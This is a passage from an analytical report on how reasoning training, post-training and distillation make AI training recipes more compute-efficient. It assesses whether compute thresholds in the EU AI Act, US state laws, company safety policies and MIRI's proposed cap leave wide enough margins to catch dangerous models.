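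The factor of 3,900 is less impressive than it looks. Base models learn to continue text, so making them bigger is probably a very inefficient way to teach them to follow instructions.

### Reasoning models

OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in late 2024. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated how much pre-training compute a model without reasoning training would need to match o1. They fitted an S-curve to the scores and pre-training compute of OpenAI's GPT models. On GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions, they estimated that such a model would need about 9 times the compute of GPT-4o, which they took to be o1's base model.

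They repeated the calculation with other OpenAI models, with two mathematics tests, and with Anthropic's upgrade from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The Claude results ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10. They think reasoning training probably added less than 20 per cent to the training compute of the OpenAI models.

These estimates are rough because Ho and Berg had few data points and had to guess which base model each reasoning model was built on. The GPT models also improved in other ways as they grew, so the fitted curve overstates the effect of compute. Ho and Berg note that this could make their factors too low.

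Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with or without extended thinking, so the effect of its training can be separated from the effect of thinking time. The two contributed about equally on a logarithmic scale, so if the total gain were a factor of 10, each would account for a factor of about 3. But even with extended thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as the older model, so part of the gain credited to training may come from longer answers.

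The philosopher Toby Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* finds from the same data that the reasoning model is only slightly ahead of its predecessor when both write the same number of tokens. Most of its advantage comes from chains of reasoning about 30 times as long. The training was still necessary, because it allowed the model to make good use of the extra length.

### What more reinforcement learning buys

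OpenAI's charts for o1 show that scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose with more compute for either reinforcement learning or thinking. A 100-fold increase in thinking time raised the score from about 20 to 80 per cent, while a 100-fold increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 per cent. Ord calculates that at that rate, it would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times as much thinking.

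Ord also cites earlier estimates that a 1,000-fold increase in thinking time is worth about a 100-fold increase in pre-training. Combining the two gives a conversion from reinforcement learning to pre-training:

pre-training factor = (reinforcement learning factor)^(1/3)

Ten times as much reinforcement learning would then improve a model only about as much as 2.2 times as much pre-training. Scaling up reinforcement learning was still an efficient use of compute at first. If reinforcement learning takes 1 per cent as much compute as pre-training, increasing it tenfold raises the total by only 9 per cent.

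Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that Ord read these slopes from a few points on charts whose compute axis had no numbers. Better methods can also change the slope. In one reinforcement learning study that used much less compute, one algorithm's slope was more than twice another's. Developers had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was such a small part of the cost, so the returns may well have improved since o1. The 10,000 figure is best treated as an estimate from one company's early experience with one kind of problem.

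Experiments with small models allow a more direct measurement. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pre-trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human chess games, fine-tuned them on written-out lines of play, and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. Over the range they tested, each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning added roughly the same amount to a model's success rate, and that amount was larger for models pre-trained on more data. They found the same pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics.

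A single factor can't describe the gain from reinforcement learning for all models, because better pre-trained models gain more from it. The fitted formula also implies that the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rises with the budget, from about 20 per cent for a 50-million-parameter model to 28 per cent for a 680-million-parameter one. Chess puzzles are very different from the work of a frontier model, but both figures are far above the old share of about 1 per cent.

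Reinforcement learning improved the larger chess models much less when they had 16 attempts at each puzzle. On easy puzzles, it mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes made the model more likely to play correct moves it had almost never chosen, but it also reinforced wrong ones. Much of the gain was therefore in reliability, and sampling many answers before reinforcement learning could have revealed some of the same ability.

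### Why a gain in mathematics may not carry over

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used about 7,000 model checkpoints to estimate how good a model can become after post-training at each level of pre-training compute. They defined this limit as the score that only the top 2 per cent of post-trained models exceed. Base models were already close to the limit on MMLU-Pro but far below it on MATH Level 5 and on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions.

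The ceiling for mathematics also kept rising at fixed compute, while the ceilings on four of the six benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, were fairly stable. Uneven post-training may therefore be one reason Mertens and colleagues found a spread of 186 on MATH Level 5 but only 41 on MMLU-Pro.

Mathematics suits reinforcement learning because a program can check the answer, and companies have worked hard on it. Writing a program that can tell good fiction from bad is harder. Ho and Berg found that reasoning models barely improved on a creative writing benchmark or on GeoBench, where a model guesses where someone took a photograph. Scores showed essentially no gain on about a tenth of the benchmarks they examined and rose by more than 5 percentage points on most of the others. Since benchmarks tend to consist of closed questions with checkable answers, the share of real tasks that gain little is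 probably higher than a tenth.

Thinking can even move a model away from the ordinary meaning of a sentence. People usually take "some of the guests left" to mean that not all of them did. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) reports that thinking made 30 of 40 open models less likely to read "some", "or" or both in the everyday way. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the drop was 28 percentage points for "some" and 39 for "or". But thinking also improved some kinds of language understanding, making Qwen3-8B 22 points more accurate on questions about what a sentence presupposes.

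A factor of 10 from a mathematics test is therefore weak evidence about skills such as persuasion or laboratory planning. The factor for those skills might be close to 1, or larger if somebody finds a good way to check the answers.

### Two Qwen models

Alibaba released Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Qwen3-30B-A3B about seven and a half months apart. The older model is dense and took about 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The newer one is a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) reports 36 trillion tokens of pre-training data, so training the newer model took 6 to 7 × 10²³ FLOP, a little under a tenth of the older model's compute.

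Before post-training, the two base models score nearly alike, so pre-training had become about ten times as efficient, or perhaps only five times. The Qwen3 Technical Report says that Qwen3's mixture-of-experts models perform comparably to dense Qwen 2.5 models with ten times the active parameters. For this model, the dense equivalent would be the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, which took about five times as much compute, hence the lower estimate.

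Most of the pre-training gain seems to come from architecture. *Qwen3 Technical Report* compares dense and mixture-of-experts Qwen3 models trained on the same data, and finds that the mixture-of-experts models perform similarly with a fifth of the active parameters. The dense Qwen3-32B took almost as much compute to train as Qwen2.5-72B, and their base models scored 61.6 and 62.1 per cent on MATH. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-32B led by 65.5 to 58.1, a gain that would take about 2.5 times the compute at the usual slope.

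After post-training, Qwen3-30B-A3B with thinking is well ahead of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The base models were level, so the lead must come from better post-training and more thinking time. Nobody has reliably converted this lead into an efficiency factor, because Ho and Berg had too few Qwen models with known scores to fit a curve. If the gain is similar to the tenfold gain for o1 and Claude, the newer model is 50 to 100 times as efficient on mathematics and science, and at least half of that improvement (on a logarithmic scale) came after pre-training.

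The lead also depends on letting the model think long enough. *When are likely answers right?* (2026) describes an experiment that enabled thinking in Qwen3 models without raising the limit on answer length. Scores often fell on three of six test sets, mostly because the models ran out of tokens before they reached an answer.

Qwen3-30B-A3B's compute total leaves out the compute used to train the models it learned from. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that it learned both its thinking and non-thinking modes from Alibaba's flagship Qwen3 models, the larger of which took about 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Training both this teacher and the student would take about 5.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, only 30 per cent less than Qwen2.5-72B took. Alibaba also trained Qwen3 on some text generated by Qwen2.5 models, so the pre-training gain is partly due to those earlier models.

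### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, is more capable than GPT-4.5, released that February, but probably took less compute to train. Epoch AI estimates that reasoning training let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In its example, if GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train, the new techniques could match its performance with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training.

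A second estimate comes from the gap in capability between GPT-5, which scores 150 on Epoch AI's index, and GPT-4.5, which scores 137.6. At the average Llama slope, a gain that large would take about 22 times as much compute. If GPT-5 used a fifth as much compute as Grok 4, it used about a quarter as much as GPT-4.5, which would make its recipe more than 80 times as efficient as GPT-4.5's. That figure includes everything OpenAI changed between the two models, as well as GPT-5's thinking time, so post-training accounts for only part of it.

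GPT-4.5 doesn't seem to have been badly pre-trained. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow fitted a trend to Meta's Llama 3 models and found that GPT-4.5 performed at least as well as its extra pre-training compute would predict. OpenAI could in principle have given this larger model the same reasoning training. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI lacked the time, the post-training data and the compute for experiments, while competitors were already ahead in coding.

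Much less is known about later models. Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5, because post-training had grown too fast to remain a small part of the total. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) attributes major recent gains to increases in reinforcement learning compute. GPT-6 Astra's training compute is unpublished, so nobody outside OpenAI can check the prediction or say how efficient the model's training recipe is. On Epoch AI's index, the model set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, below Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

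### Moving a model after it has been assessed

Post-training can improve a model that already exists, including one that somebody has tested and judged safe, whereas better data or a better architecture helps only the next model that a developer pre-trains.

The July 2025 thinking version of Alibaba's largest Qwen3 model scored 5.4 points higher on Epoch AI's index than the April original, although both have the same listed training compute. At the average rate at which Llama models' scores rose with training compute, a gain of that size would take about 4 times as much compute, though the error ranges on such scores are wide.

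A company other than the original developer can train a model further. Cursor, which makes programming software, built Composer 2.5 from the public weights of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, a report from DeepLearning.AI, Cursor trained the model on a large amount of additional code and then used reinforcement learning in a simulated version of its own software. Composer 2.5 ranked third on an Artificial Analysis index of coding agents. A forecast based on Moonshot's training run, or a test of Moonshot's release, would be a poor guide to how well Cursor's version programs.

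Davidson and colleagues noted in 2023 that few organisations could afford to pre-train a frontier model, but many could afford to fine-tune one or write a scaffold for it. They suggested that safety tests should allow for abilities that people might add later.

Uneven adoption of a new technique can greatly widen the spread. If the 10th and 90th percentiles differ tenfold before reasoning training, and half the models then gain another factor of 10 from it, the spread would rise to about 45-fold. It would fall back once every developer had adopted the technique, as most leading developers now have. If the remaining differences in post-training separate the 10th and 90th percentiles by a factor of 3, they would account for about a quarter of the variation in general ability. The share is probably higher for mathematics or programming.

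### Would it help to count reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning no longer takes a negligible amount of compute. Ord points to a chart from xAI's launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, which suggests the company used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. If so, counting only pre-training would understate the total by about half. Another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning from there would raise total training compute 5.5-fold, whereas developers could once make such an increase with little effect on the total.

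Counting the compute used in post-training removes part of the apparent gain in efficiency. If post-training is worth a 10-fold increase in compute but doubles the total, the recipe is only five times as efficient. Future surprises of this kind are also less likely, because reinforcement learning could be scaled up with little effect on total compute only while it was a small part of training.

The operations used in reinforcement learning are harder to count, though. Much of the training time goes to generating text, which uses chips less efficiently than pre-training does. When Epoch AI estimates operations from chip-hours, it assumes 5 to 20 per cent utilisation for reinforcement learning and 15 to 35 per cent for pre-training. The same number of reinforcement learning chip-hours could therefore mean a fourfold difference in operations.

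A complete count of the compute used to train one model would also miss any reinforcement learning its developer had already done on a second model and then distilled into the first. The Qwen team reports that distillation from a stronger teacher gave its smaller models better results than reinforcement learning did, and was more efficient.

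## What margins do compute-based warning schemes leave?

A warning scheme has to raise an alarm before a model becomes dangerous. Its margin is the difference in compute between the alarm and the point at which the dangerous capability is expected. Some AI companies once published such margins. Laws set only the number of operations at which scrutiny begins, because nobody knows how much compute it takes to produce, for example, a model that could help someone build a biological weapon.

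For a law, we can at least measure how far the threshold lies below the largest known training run, Grok 4's, which used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This distance is an imperfect substitute, and the largest runs of 2026 are probably bigger than Grok 4's.

### The European Union's threshold

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses a systemic risk, if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. The notice can be due before training starts, since developers plan their use of chips in advance.

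The presumption can be wrong in either direction. A developer can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, although it can't rely on safeguards to avoid the classification. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

Training Grok 4 took 50 times as much compute as the threshold (1.7 orders of magnitude more). When negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023, the largest training run in Epoch AI's list was Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at an estimated 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or five times the threshold (0.7 orders of magnitude more). The gap has since grown by an order of magnitude because developers trained larger models.

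The EU AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, rather than by a fixed level of danger. The European Commission expects the level of capability this requires to rise. A compute threshold meant to identify the leading models should go up as they use more compute, whereas one meant to catch a particular dangerous ability should come down as training becomes more efficient.

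Most of the political pressure has been to raise the threshold. In July 2025, Bertuzzi reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies (*EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, 2025). Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. According to LexisNexis, an internal note made reviewing the threshold a priority for 2026 but gave low priority to work on other criteria for systemic risk (*EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). By April 2026, the Commission still hadn't committed to a change (Bertuzzi, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026).

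The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models, order a developer to reduce risks or withdraw a model from the market, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

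### What counts towards the total

The Commission's general rule is that developers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. This includes compute used for pre-training, post-training and generating synthetic data that aren't public. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it has to count the compute for all 100. Developers can leave out compute used for safety tests and for experiments that only taught their staff something.

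Developers can also leave the compute that trained a distillation teacher out of their count. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, Alibaba would have to count the compute used to generate the teachers' answers, but not the compute used to train the teachers. A developer might train a teacher far above the threshold, keep it for internal research and release only a student below the threshold. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research before they reach the market, so the rules might not cover the teacher either. The Commission could still designate the student, but it would have to notice how capable the student was.

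If the original developer trains a model further, even after release, the Commission treats the result as the same model and adds the extra compute to its total. A different company that modifies the model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Kimi K2.5, which Cursor turned into a programming model, that threshold would be about 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

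A limit of a third more compute allows an increase of only 0.12 orders of magnitude. But reasoning training was worth a factor of about 10 on some tests and probably took less than 20 per cent more compute, so another company could make an improvement of that size without reaching the limit.

The estimates can also be off by 30 per cent. A developer that reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith may have used slightly more than 10²⁵.

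### California and New York

The main American threshold, 10²⁶ operations, is ten times higher. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required companies to tell the government about models trained with more compute than that, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California uses the same threshold in SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. SB 53 counts the compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as for the original training run. Its heaviest duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

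New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and a requirement that the training compute cost more than $100 million. That version also covered a model distilled from such a model if the compute for the distilled model itself cost more than $5 million. The distillation rule would close much of the gap that the EU's counting rule leaves. The governor signed the act that December, after agreeing with the legislature on amendments to bring it closer to California's law.

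A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP is a fifth of Grok 4's training compute, or 0.7 orders of magnitude below it. The EU's threshold was about as far below the largest known training run when negotiators agreed on it.

### Which models are above the thresholds?

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models that it estimated were trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and another 22 that it thought used less but couldn't rule out. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028.

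Far fewer models are known to be above 10²⁶. Grok 3 was the first in Epoch AI's data, and Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5, Grok 4 and, more speculatively, Claude Opus 4 are also above the threshold. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 by the start of 2027 (10 to 80 across its scenarios) and more than 200 by 2030. It includes only notable models and counts all versions built on one large training run as one model. Outsiders can't check the figure for 2027, because companies have not published the training compute of their leading closed models.

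Some very capable models are below both thresholds:

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Epoch AI index | Above 10²⁵? | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146.6 | No | No |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.4 | No | No |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 149.7 | Just below | No |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 141.8 | Yes | No |
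| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 139.1 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 137.6 | Yes | Yes |

The three models with the least compute have the highest scores. They are also the newest, and they can reason at length before answering, so the gaps in the table reflect a year of progress as well as differences between developers. Even so, a regulator who relied on compute alone would have examined the three weaker models and missed the three stronger ones.

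DeepSeek-V4-Pro is so close to the EU's threshold that the counting rules could determine whether it crosses. The figure in the table covers only pre-training, and 3 per cent more compute would put the model over the threshold. Post-training and private synthetic data probably add more than that. GPT-5 is in a similar position in the United States. If it used a fifth of Grok 4's compute, its total was almost exactly 10²⁶ FLOP.

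### Testing intervals in company policies

Companies face a different problem from regulators. A developer knows which model it is training, but it has to decide how often to stop and test it. The first three major policies answered in terms of effective compute, which counts a better recipe as well as a larger run:

| Policy | New tests after effective compute grows by | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
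| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, December 2023 | 2 times | 0.30 |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, September 2023 | 4 times | 0.60 |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, May 2024 | 6 times | 0.78 |

Anthropic and Google DeepMind also planned new tests after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

Only Anthropic gave a size for its safety buffer. In its first policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to detect warning signs before a model needed stronger safeguards, and to pause training if the safeguards weren't ready. It aimed to set the warning threshold a factor of six below the dangerous capability level, measured in effective compute. In the worst case, a model would test just below the warning threshold and then grow fourfold in effective compute before the next round of tests. It would still be a factor of 1.5, or 0.18 orders of magnitude, below the dangerous level.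 Google DeepMind promised an adequate buffer but didn't give its size.

The policy also counted a model as dangerous if later post-training costing less than 1 per cent of its total training cost would make it so. That allowance was sensible in 2023, but companies now spend a much larger share on post-training.

These numbers have mostly disappeared. Google DeepMind's revision of February 2025 replaced the sixfold interval with regular tests with an alert level, which the company can adjust if progress speeds up. OpenAI's revision of April 2025 replaced the twofold interval with a list of occasions for testing, such as the release of a new frontier model or an unexpectedly large gain from an update. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, February 2025) advised companies and governments to build adequate margins of safety into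 their thresholds.

Anthropic kept its interval the longest. The second version of its policy required a full assessment when a model reached four times the effective compute of the last one assessed, or when six months of post-training improvements had built up. Anthropic had raised the time limit from three months to avoid rushed tests. The third version, from February 2026, relies on Risk Reports that assess the company's models and safeguards together. Anthropic said it would publish these every three to six months.

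Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) describes its thresholds by what a model can do. One threshold is the ability to replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new biological weapon. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, so it asks for a strong overall argument that the model is safe. Another reason it gives for loosening its commitments in general is that developers with weaker protections would set the pace if one company paused alone. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* concludes that it is better to be honest about such constraints than to retain commitments the company won't follow.

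We can convert the new schedule back into compute. In an example in the policy, effective compute grows ninefold in an ordinary year, threefold from larger runs and threefold from better algorithms. At that rate, it would grow threefold in six months, or 0.48 orders of magnitude, which is less than the old fourfold interval. If progress were twice as fast, it would grow ninefold in six months, or 0.95 orders of magnitude, which is more than the old sixfold buffer. A calendar-based schedule therefore protects least when progress is fastest, unless the company also tests whenever a model becomes much more capable.

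### A cap on training

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that expects superhuman AI to be catastrophic, has proposed a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and place those between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025).

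Grok 4's training compute was 500 times the cap, a difference of 2.7 orders of magnitude. The cap would rule out Olmo 3 32B, which a non-profit institute trained with 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Qwen3-30B-A3B, trained with 6 to 7 × 10²³ FLOP, would be legal under supervision.

A cap needs a wider margin than a threshold for testing because no later test would catch a dangerous model trained with less compute than the cap. The draft treaty allows its governing body to lower the cap as training becomes more efficient, and it restricts research that would produce such efficiency gains. It also requires countries to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. At 40 per cent utilisation, a hidden cluster of that size would take about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and about five years to reach 10²⁴.

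### What is a compute threshold for?

The best-known defence of compute thresholds is Heim and Koessler (2024), *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*. They accept that compute is a crude guide to capability and an even cruder one to risk. But they argue that a regulator can't test every model, or any model that doesn't exist yet, whereas a developer can estimate compute before training begins, and a cloud provider can help verify it without learning the developer's secrets. Because compute costs money, a threshold also spares small companies. Developers can't easily evade it, because using less compute with the same recipe makes a worse model.

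Heim and Koessler therefore want to use compute only to select models for closer examination. Tests of what those models can do would then help determine which safeguards they need. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, recommend the same approach. They would prefer to base decisions on direct estimates of risk, but consider these too unreliable for now.

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued against the thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker's main objection is that nobody has shown that models become more dangerous at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP. Scaling laws predict a model's average error in predicting text, which is a poor guide to when a particular ability will appear. The relationship between compute and capability also keeps changing as data and methods improve.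 Hooker cites Llama 3 8B, which outperformed the older Falcon 180B with about a fifth of the training compute. If small models can overtake large ones this quickly, a fixed threshold will miss dangerous models and burden harmless ones.

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker raises some relevant problems but neglects what a first filter can do. That seems fair, since a filter can be useful without being accurate. But it still has to miss few of the models that matter, and events have supported Hooker's view on this point.

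Heim and Koessler expected better algorithms to weaken the link between compute and risk gradually, but the gains from reasoning training came within months. They also advised regulators to ignore post-training compute, partly because it was usually about 1 per cent of pre-training compute and, in the cases they knew of, at most about 14 per cent. A year later, xAI seems to have used about as much compute for Grok 4's reinforcement learning as for its pre-training.

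Heim's advice has since changed. In a 2025 study, Erben, Heim and colleagues acknowledge that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened. They recommend counting all computation that directly updates a model's parameters unless there is a specific reason to exclude it. They advise against using compute to track a fixed level of capability, and suggest setting the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

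Heim and Koessler's practical argument has held up better, because leading developers still use very large training runs and no other measure is available as early. A proposal in the Commission's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* would instead rank finished models by benchmark scores, using the kind of analysis that Ruan and colleagues applied to 77 models. That would have flagged DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but only after it had been trained.

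The two sides are now closer than they were in 2024. Hooker also recommended replacing fixed numbers with a threshold that moves with the distribution of models, and combining compute with other signs of risk. A moving threshold would keep the number of models manageable for a unit of 36 people. But 33 models were above 10²⁵ FLOP by mid-2025, so picking out the top 10 to 20 would mean raising the EU's threshold. Models as capable as DeepSeek-V4-Pro would then be even further below it.

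## Is the spread wider than those margins?

The margins in these schemes range from a factor of 1.5, the worst case under Anthropic's first policy, to a factor of 500, the gap between MIRI's proposed cap and the largest known training run. We can compare them with the spread by calculating how large a margin would have to be to cover it.

Suppose the median recipe needs training compute C to reach some dangerous capability. Suppose also that recipe efficiency is normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of 0.63 orders of magnitude. This corresponds to the factor of 41 between the 10th and 90th percentiles that Mertens and colleagues found. Finally, suppose each model's recipe is independent of the others. None of these assumptions is exactly right, so the results are illustrations, not estimates of real risk.

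### One model at a time

A model trained with m times less compute than C has the capability if its recipe is at least m times as efficient as the average. The probability of this is

P = 1 − Φ(log₁₀(m) / 0.63)

where Φ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given number of standard deviations. Five per cent of recipes are more than 1.645 standard deviations above the average. To be 95 per cent sure that a model has not reached the capability, the alarm must therefore sit below C by a factor of

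m = 10^(1.645 × 0.63) ≈ 11

For 99 per cent certainty, the number of standard deviations is 2.326 and the factor is about 29.

A margin this wide produces many false alarms. Of the models trained with exactly C/11, 19 out of 20 do not have the capability.

Under the same assumptions, the difference between two independent recipes has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.63, or 0.89 orders of magnitude. A model trained with 4 times less compute than another would therefore be the more capable of the two about 25 per cent of the time. With 10 times less compute, the figure is 13 per cent, and with 100 times less, it is about 1 per cent.

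### The first model to cross

A warning scheme has to catch the first model that reaches the capability, and that model is unlikely to have an average recipe. If 20 developers train models with equal compute, the model with the most efficient recipe reaches the capability first. On average, that recipe is 1.87 standard deviations better than the mean, or about 15 times as efficient.

| Number of models | Average advantage of the best recipe | Margin for 95% certainty that none has crossed |
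|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 11 |
| 5 | 5.4 | 29 |
| 20 | 15 | 58 |
| 100 | 38 | 117 |

An alarm set at one-eleventh of C therefore gives much less protection than it seems to. If 20 developers each train a model with slightly less compute than would trigger it, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one of the models has the capability.

These figures are for independent recipes, but many models descend from the same base model, and one developer's models usually have a lot in common. If 20 models amount to only five separate recipes, the row for five applies.

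A regulator could also measure the most efficient models directly instead of assuming a normal distribution. Zhang and colleagues did this with curves for the top 2 per cent of post-trained models on six benchmarks. At 10²⁴ FLOP of pre-training, the curves are at 56 per cent on MMLU-Pro and 54 per cent on MATH Level 5. When they checked the curves against models released in the following months, the share of newer models above the curve was within 2 percentage points of the intended 2 per cent on four benchmarks. The curves also held for about 2,400 more open models released up to March 2026, with MATH Level 5 as the main exception.

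Over the period covered by the data, the estimated top-2-per-cent score for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3 to 94 per cent on MATH Level 5 and from 15 to 52 per cent on MMLU-Pro. Extra compute probably explains part of both increases, because newer models of a given size usually train on more text. Even so, a threshold based on general knowledge might have stayed valid for a year or two while one based on mathematics failed.

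### A narrower or wider spread

The standard deviation of 0.63 is itself uncertain, and the margins change a great deal across the range of estimates, from models with equal practice to scores on competition mathematics:

| Factor between 10th and 90th percentiles | Standard deviation | 95% margin, one model | 99% margin, one model | 95% margin, none of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 (equal practice) | 0.195 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
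| 10 (general ability, corrected) | 0.39 | 4.4 | 8.1 | 12 |
| 41 (MMLU-Pro) | 0.63 | 11 | 29 | 58 |
| 186 (MATH Level 5) | 0.89 | 29 | 118 | 310 |

The width of the spread matters more than any other assumption because it sits in the exponent. Doubling the standard deviation squares the margin.

The shape of the distribution matters more for catching rare cases than for a single model. One alternative is a Student t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which has more extreme recipes at both ends. If we scale it to give the same factor of 41, the 95 per cent margin rises only from 11 to 13, but the 99 per cent margin rises from 29 to 69 and the margin for 20 models from 58 to nearly 400. Nobody has enough data on the most efficient 1 per cent of recipes to know which shape is more accurate.

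### What a regulator can see

The standard deviation of 0.63 understates the uncertainty for a regulator who knows only a model's training compute, because it leaves out differences between developers and release periods. Including them raises the standard deviation to about 0.75 and the 95 per cent margin to 17.

The required margin also grows over time as efficiency improves. If the regulator leaves a threshold unchanged for two years while efficiency triples annually, the margin grows ninefold, to about 150. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, it grows to about 620.

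To compare this with real thresholds, we have to guess how much compute a dangerous capability requires. Suppose the average recipe reaches it at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as much as xAI used for Grok 4. The next table gives the chance that a model just below each threshold already has the capability, using the standard deviation of 0.75.

| Threshold | Factor below the danger point | When set | Two years later, 3 times a year | Two years later, 6 times a year |
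|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ (MIRI's cap) | 500 | 0.02% | 1% | 6% |
| 10²⁵ (EU) | 50 | 1% | 16% | 42% |
| 10²⁶ (California and New York) | 5 | 18% | 63% | 87% |

On these assumptions, the spread alone is wider than the American thresholds' margins. The EU's margin is wide enough at first, but drift removes most of it within two years. These chances are also for a single model. Several developers may train models just below a threshold, which would make it more likely that at least one exceeds the margin.

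All the percentages depend on the danger point. If the average recipe needed ten times as much compute, the EU's margin would be 500 instead of 50, and its row would match the current row for MIRI's cap.

A regulator who also knows a model's developer and release date can compare it with that developer's other recent models. This leaves only the differences between individual models, so the standard deviation is 0.63 and the margin is 11. Knowing the release date helps more than knowing the developer, because correcting for two years of drift reduces the margin by a factor of 9 or more, while knowing the developer reduces it only from about 17 to 11.

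In practice, the regulator would get only part of this benefit. It would need to keep measuring how efficient the average recipe is, and estimates of drift still differ widely. The averages for individual developers are also uncertain, especially for companies that publish little.

### Forecasting a single recipe

A developer that scales up its own recipe faces much less uncertainty about capability, because the data, architecture and training method stay the same. Ruan and colleagues found that general ability followed the logarithm of compute closely within each of a dozen model families, with an R² of 0.94 or more. Some of these families have only three or four models, and a close fit is easier to get with so few points.

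Developers can also forecast a large run's final loss before the run finishes. They train a series of small models, fit a curve to their losses, and extend the curve to the compute of the large run. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI used this method to predict GPT-4's final loss accurately from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It made the forecast shortly after the run began, without using any partial results.

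Newer forecasts come with published error figures. The open-model project Marin registered in advance a forecast of the final loss for the largest model in its Delphi series, which has 25 billion parameters and took 10²³ FLOP to train. Marin's *About Delphi* reports that the forecast was within 0.2 per cent of the actual loss and used 300 times less compute than the training run.

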